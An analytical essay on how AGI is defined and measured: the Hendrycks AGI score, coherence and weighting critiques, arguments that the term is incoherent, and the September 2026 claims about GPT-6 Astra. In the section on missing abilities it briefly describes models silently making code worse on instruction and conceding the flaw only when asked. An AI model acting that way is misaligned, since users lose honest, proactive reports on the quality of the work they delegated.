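GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage because it failed all three parts: linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of events and stories, and recalling things word for word. Graders must run these tests in a new session with external tools switched off. Within one session, a language model can refer back to earlier text in its context window, the material it can process at once. The conversation doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so the model has no record of the conversation in a new session.

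Developers work around models' memory problems by relying on their strengths in other areas, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". One method is to put weeks of notes or an entire software project into a very long context window. They argue that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and won't work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. Another method is to let the model search for facts, which makes up for unreliable recall but also hides the lack of a memory that grows with experience. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

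The line between a workaround and an ability isn't obvious. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which can reason at length in writing before it answers. They didn't count this as a workaround, although it also uses skill with text to make up for weaker reasoning. People, too, rely on diaries and calendars to remember things. The ban on tools makes sense for testing what the model itself retains, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether a complete product can do a job.

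No AGI score for a 2026 model appears to have come out. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) used the 2025 results for GPT-5 as its "frontier-model scores". A current score would have been useful in September 2026, when Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said "I do think we're there" about GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or test.

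The zero for storage may well be out of date, but there is little direct evidence either way. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with suitable software around it would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100%. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests a developer's memory features can make a large difference within a game, but the AGI score requires recall in a new session after days of other activity. A grader would also have to decide whether a product's saved notes are part of the system or an external tool.

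### What a total can hide

Adding up the domain scores lets strengths in some domains make up for weaknesses in others. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, and would then have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total that penalises uneven profiles. It uses a family of averages:

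average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is a domain score, n is the number of domains, and p controls how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, found by multiplying the n scores and taking the nth root. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which a weak domain lowers even more. For two domains with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the three averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.18. Fourati's coherence measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

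One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean is zero however good the others are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zero with a floor of 0.000001, described as a minimal detectable level of competence. With the scores in the table written as fractions, the geometric mean is then about 15%. (Fourati reports 16%, using the first version of the scores.) With a floor of 0.01, the geometric mean would be about 39%, and the coherence measure would rise from 24% to about 36%.

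Nobody has measured whether GPT-5's long-term storage was a millionth or a hundredth of a person's, so the choice between these figures is arbitrary. Fourati notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and a different floor would remove the similarity. Fourati is right that the ordinary average overstates an uneven system's ability, but the size of the correction depends mostly on a floor chosen to make the formula work.

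The zero also depends on how the domains are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues link storage and retrieval to separate CHC abilities, whereas Reynolds describes them as a single broad ability. If they formed one domain worth 20 points, GPT-5 would score 4. Its total would still be 57%, but its geometric mean would be about 49% without any floor, counting the combined domain twice.

### A checklist or a cluster

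Reynolds objects that Hendrycks and colleagues treat intelligence as a "flat checklist". Giving every domain equal weight implies that speed matters as much as retention, but a slow system can still learn over time, while one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. Reynolds sees general intelligence as a cluster of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working together under strain. For example, someone whose working memory suffers from stress may rely more on what they already know.

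On this view, testers should give more weight to abilities that others depend on. Reynolds gives illustrative weights, based partly on how closely each ability is tied to g in people. Reasoning gets 14%; knowledge and mathematics get 13% each; working memory and reading/writing get 12% each; vision and hearing get 8% each; storage and retrieval get 7% each; and speed gets 6%.

Applying these weights to the table raises GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%. This is awkward for the objection, which began with a system that cannot form memories. The weights are based largely on people, nearly all of whom can form memories, so memory storage gets a weight of only 7%. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point, to be revised when researchers can weaken one ability in an AI system and see which others get worse.

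Reynolds also objects to testing only once. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first result alone is misleading. The memory tests already involve a delay, but most of the others don't. Reynolds would repeat the whole set under altered conditions and check whether the model's strengths and weaknesses kept the same pattern, whether it retained what it had been taught, and whether it corrected its mistakes over repeated attempts. The first check correlates the old and new profiles. That correlation would still be perfect if every score halved, so testers would need to report the scores as well.

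### Whether human tests suit machines

A larger concern than the weights is that CHC theory describes how people differ from one another, and abilities may not be organised in the same way in a machine. The theory is also disputed within psychology. A 2019 paper by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom covers empirical, clinical and policy challenges to it. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to that paper but don't discuss its arguments.

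Some studies have looked for a general factor in AI systems, using models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Krakauer describes a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, in which a single factor explained about 66% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to reason about new problems.

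Krakauer's own data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, far more than in people. On four benchmarks, the share explained by one factor fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. This could mean that models were becoming more specialised, but the later group had only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

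Even a strong general factor is hard to interpret, because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, which would produce high correlations however the models worked internally. Models also share much of their training data, and developers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. The main benchmarks in Krakauer's analysis test knowledge, mathematics and coding, so they can't show whether memory or hearing forms a separate ability in machines.

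GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which is a reason for caution about using human tests to assess models. A person who had never been able to form lasting memories could not have learned calculus, but a model learns mathematics in training and can then use it without learning anything more. The same test may also measure different things in people and models. When a person repeats a list of words, the result shows how much they can hold in mind, whereas a language model still has the list in its input.

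Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They write that tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict people's performance on other mental tests well, but may not do so for AI. They therefore give every domain the same weight, to avoid assuming that the abilities most important in people are also the most important in machines. This is a sensible way to set the weights, but the choice of domains still depends on a theory about people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says one advantage of that choice is that the domains were fixed in advance, so a developer can't pass by picking the areas in which its system excels.

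### Abilities that are not on the list

Factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. If all healthy adults did something equally well, their scores wouldn't differ and no factor would appear, even if a machine couldn't do it at all. A list of human abilities based on factor analysis could therefore leave out abilities that an AI system lacks.

Users of models from GPT-5's generation had reason to suspect such a gap. A model might restructure a program exactly as instructed, make the code more confusing, and agree that the change was a bad idea only when the user asked. A competent colleague would have raised the problem first. None of the ten domains directly tests whether a system questions a bad instruction. DeepMind's 2026 list, by Burnell and colleagues, does include metacognition as a separate faculty.

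Todd expects that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to test. According to Todd, the models of early 2026 were still worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days and at dealing with people trying to cheat them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related criticism that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out autonomous action and don't state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

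Hendrycks and his co-authors answer some of these complaints in their paper. They say that the list isn't exhaustive and that other collections of tasks and weights could be reasonable. The list does include social skills, with empathy under common sense, recognising facial expressions under vision, and understanding other people's beliefs under reasoning. They deliberately exclude specialised job skills because they want to measure mental abilities and don't claim to predict which jobs AI will automate. This is a fair answer to anyone who wanted an economic forecast, but it doesn't address the example of the badly restructured program, since knowing when to question an instruction is also a mental ability.

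## The case that AGI cannot be coherently defined

The designers of these measures disagree about how to measure AGI, but they all assume there is something to measure, which some critics doubt. One group thinks the word "general" contradicts itself, and another critic thinks a claim of AGI means nothing until someone names the tasks. Others say the dispute is about values, so evidence can't settle it, or that aiming for AGI harms research whatever the term means. In September 2026 two executives announced AGI without naming a test, which gave the critics a real example.

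### General, human or universal

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) argue that a definition of AGI based on human abilities isn't general, because people are good at only a narrow range of tasks. They argue that a definition covering every task a computer could in principle do is general, but that nobody could build a system that meets it.

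Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the best player in history, but a programmer can write software that beats him without much difficulty. Carlsen seems good at chess because people compare him with other people. Goldfeder and colleagues think the same bias affects how people see human intelligence as a whole. Evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, and they rarely notice what they can't do, such as navigating by echo as well as a bat. On these grounds, the researchers reject both the definition behind Hendrycks's AGI score and Chollet's definition, pointing out that Chollet himself called human intelligence general only "in a limited sense".

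The other side of the dilemma is universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores a system on every environment that a computer could simulate:

universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the system's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that environment. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Like the quantities in Chollet's formula, K cannot be computed in general.

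Goldfeder and colleagues call this goal infeasible because a system with finite resources can't be good at infinitely many tasks. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But that average counts every problem equally, and most possible problems have no pattern to learn. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments more weight, so a system that looks for simple patterns first has an advantage. The measure also has no pass mark, so a system can be scored without being good at everything.

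When LeCun made an earlier version of this argument, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited amounts of all three. Their argument is stronger, since an ordinary laptop could also run any learning program if it had unlimited time and memory.

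A simpler reply is that "general" doesn't have to mean "universal". A general practitioner can't treat every disease. Krakauer notes that psychologists already have a definition of general intelligence, which AI researchers have mostly ignored. That definition is about what different mental tests have in common, and it doesn't require anyone to be good at every task.

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the reply that their objection is only about a word. They argue that the word matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because people who think humans are general will try to copy humans and overlook what else AI could do. That may be a good reason to choose another goal, but it doesn't make the existing definitions incoherent. Hendrycks and colleagues could rename their AGI score a "human breadth score" and keep every task and result.

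Goldfeder and colleagues prefer the goal of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can learn to beat people at anything people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This is close to Chollet's definition, except that they don't want to use people as the standard. But SAI still covers every human task, so it is at least as broad as the definitions they reject. They also leave "useful" undefined, and nobody can measure the average speed of learning useful tasks until someone decides which tasks count.

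### Relative to which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, treats the choice of tasks as part of the definition. On this account, "this system is AGI" is incomplete, like saying a town is 50 kilometres away without saying from where. A complete claim specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and a budget of computing, memory, time, practice and tools. Even universal intelligence depends on such a choice, because it weights tasks by program length, which depends on the programming language.

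Majumdar derives three further results from this definition. A system can lose its AGI status after a small change in the mix of tasks, because there may be "cliff sets", groups of tasks on which its performance suddenly collapses. With finite resources, learning some tasks can improve performance on others only to a limited extent. No program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI, and this also applies to a system judging itself.

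How much the cliffs matter depends on what counts as a small change in the mix of tasks, which Majumdar measures in two ways. One is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two mixes give to any set of tasks. Suppose AGI requires success on 95% of tasks and a system manages exactly 95%. If 1% of the mix shifts from tasks it can do to tasks it can't, its success rate falls to 94%. A 1% shift can never change the success rate by more than one percentage point, so the system loses the AGI label even though its success rate has barely changed.

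The second measure, Wasserstein distance, depends on how far each task has to change to turn one mix into the other, so it can be small even if every task is slightly different. The score of a system that fails whenever someone rewords a question could then drop from 95% to almost nothing. Any test faces this danger, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues tell graders to try reworded questions.

Majumdar's result about deciding whether a system is AGI relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can always judge correctly whether other programs behave in a given way, unless all of them do or none does. The theorem also applies to checking whether a spreadsheet program adds correctly, and people still test spreadsheet programs. Majumdar's result rules out a method that is never wrong and works for every possible system, but practical testers don't need such a method. If they draw 1,000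 tasks at random and the system succeeds at 950, they can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is within 1.4 percentage points of 95%.

The result does count against schemes in which an AI repeatedly rewrites itself and relies on its own proof that each new version is AGI. Majumdar calls these schemes ill-posed. A developer could still run ordinary tests on each version and accept some risk of error.

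Most practical measures already supply much of what Majumdar asks for. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and weights, and ARC Prize uses a fixed set of games and a limit on actions. DeepMind's 2023 Levels have no task list, so the objection applies to them in full. Majumdar also objects that "human-level" is undefined because people differ so much. Burnell and colleagues partly answered this in DeepMind's 2026 framework by asking for a representative sample of adults working under the same conditions as the machine.

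### A term of praise

Specifying the tasks doesn't settle who should choose them. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones borrows the idea of an "essentially contested concept" from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. Art is a typical example because calling something art is partly a way of praising it, so two critics can know everything about a painting and still disagree about whether it is art.

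"Intelligence" is similar in several ways. The word is a compliment, it has many components, people revise its meaning as new cases appear, and rival groups know they use it differently. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared example of the concept, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. Humans are the obvious candidate, but LeCun and his co-authors deny that humans are generally intelligent.

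If the comparison holds, better evidence about AI systems won't end the argument. In 2023, when researchers said they saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued over whether it counted as AGI. On this view, the Levels, the AGI score and the ARC tests measure three different quantities, so there is no reason to expect their results to match.

Aguilera Briones is also concerned about who benefits from a definition of AGI. Whoever sets it decides when a company can say that AGI has arrived, and the announcement may affect share prices or trigger regulation. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many definitions come from AI companies and tend to match the strengths of their own models.

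The best-known defence of a loose concept is a 2026 commentary in Nature by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that any exact threshold is arbitrary but that people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. Similarly, some people are clearly tall even though there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall.

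According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, Chen and colleagues look for three levels of evidence of general intelligence. The lowest is adequate conversation, and the next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few humans achieve it. They conclude that the leading language models had already reached the first two levels and therefore had general intelligence.

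This is a good defence of vagueness, but the dispute goes beyond borderline cases. Critics object that language models need far more data than a child. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard is as good as one who took a year. Chollet's definition, however, implies that the faster learner is more intelligent. Both sides know roughly how much data the models need but disagree about whether it matters, which is the kind of disagreement Gallie described.

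Philosophers raised other objections in the comments on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin argued that a lookup table with a stored reply to every possible message could do any typed task without being intelligent. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, so it doesn't undermine practical tests, but it shows that behaviour and intelligence are different ideas. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do but dismiss the demand for physical skills as biased towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

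Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, say that Chen and colleagues have changed the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, which good benchmark results don't demonstrate. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. This is good evidence of a specific weakness in the models tested, but it doesn't show that performance-based definitions are hopeless, because such a definition could include a test of calibration.

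### Whether the goal harms research

Even someone who thinks AGI can be defined might want researchers to stop aiming for it. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call for this in their 2025 paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had already criticised benchmarks that claim to measure everything in 2021.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell whether they are making progress toward a goal that has no clear measure. They also think the field has focused too much on language models that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They want more work on "world models", which predict how a situation will develop and can be used for planning.

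They support this with a calculation by LeCun. If a model has a probability e of making a mistake at each token, the probability that n tokens contain no mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% and 10,000 tokens, that is about 1 in 22,000. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the answer. Current models often correct their own mistakes, and in mathematics a proof-checking program can reject a faulty step, so models can complete much longer tasks than the formula suggests.

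It is also unclear how much the idea of AGI has contributed to the concentration on language models. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves mention shared tools and benchmarks, and language models would probably have attracted investment under any name. ARC Prize runs its contests in the name of AGI, yet one of its 2025 prizes went to CompressARC, which has very little in common with a large language model.

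A precise measure can also do harm. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares bad intelligence tests to measuring happiness by counting a person's daily smiles. Anyone who adopted that measure would understand happiness less well. As a compromise, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a new version of the Turing test in which the judges don't reveal the tasks in advance. Developers couldn't train for a known set of questions, but the result would depend heavily on the judges.

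### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or a spiritual idea.

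That agreement once included terms that depended on the arrival of AGI. The two companies, which had a lot of money at stake, replaced those terms with a fixed period. They may have had several reasons, but the change is some of the best evidence for the sceptics.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. The Next Web (2026) reports that Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company built the OpenAI campus there. The rest of Huang's post was about how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train Astra. OpenAI's official account did not mention AGI.

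It was also Huang's second such announcement that year. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported the first in March. If AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived with a model released in September, unless Huang had changed the definition. Investors don't seem to have cared, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, tried to explain why. Their indifference counts against the theory that whoever defines AGI can move share prices.

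Gary Marcus complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. But his first reaction to the model itself was that Astra looked "pretty impressive", as quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*.

On 10 September the AGI Society, which is linked to the field's annual conference and journal, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed for AGI. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the more favourable harness. Its scores on practical computer work were lower and more varied, at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores cannot establish whether Astra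 is AGI, because there is no generally accepted test for it.

The AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for both the Turing test and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed aspects of general intelligence. Another older proposal is Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra's scores on computer tasks don't measure that ability.

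The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified it.

In responding to Huang, Marcus referred to a list of ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. If AI succeeds by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage will give $20,000. The tasks fall into three groups:

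- Four are things an ordinary adult might do: follow a new film, understand a new novel, write accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Two need professional skill: write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
- Four are at the limits of human ability: write Pulitzer-standard books, write Oscar-standard screenplays, make Nobel-standard discoveries, and convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

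Ten separate specialist systems wouldn't count, although developers may adapt a system to each task at a reasonable cost.

Astra's results are relevant to two of the tasks but do not show whether it can do either. Its ARC-AGI-3 result is evidence that it can learn new games, but ARC Prize's games are small and turn-based, while the bet covers almost any video game. Its formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof is impressive evidence on the last task, but the proposed standard is 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

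Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks demand something closer to superintelligence. That is a fair criticism of the list as a definition, since hardly any human could do eight of the ten. But Marcus and Brundage said only that eight successes would be strong evidence of AGI, not that they were necessary for it. Forrester also notes that Marcus had helped write Hendrycks's definition before turning to this one.

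In the argument over Astra, Huxiu counts six evaluations that point to six different conclusions, and argues that if AGI had arrived, the argument would be over. That doesn't follow, because people who use different definitions can go on disagreeing however capable the systems become.

Huxiu also reports figures that fit Majumdar's position better. Astra could work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only about 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. Neither figure is in dispute. Whether it is true to claim that Astra can do a day's work therefore depends on the reliability required, which anyone making the claim can state.

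The bet also suggests that rivals can agree on a standard. Marcus is a prominent sceptic of current AI and Brundage expects rapid progress, but they agreed on the tasks, the threshold and the deadline nearly two years before Huang and Brockman spoke. They left the harder judgements, such as whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar, to a panel that both must approve.
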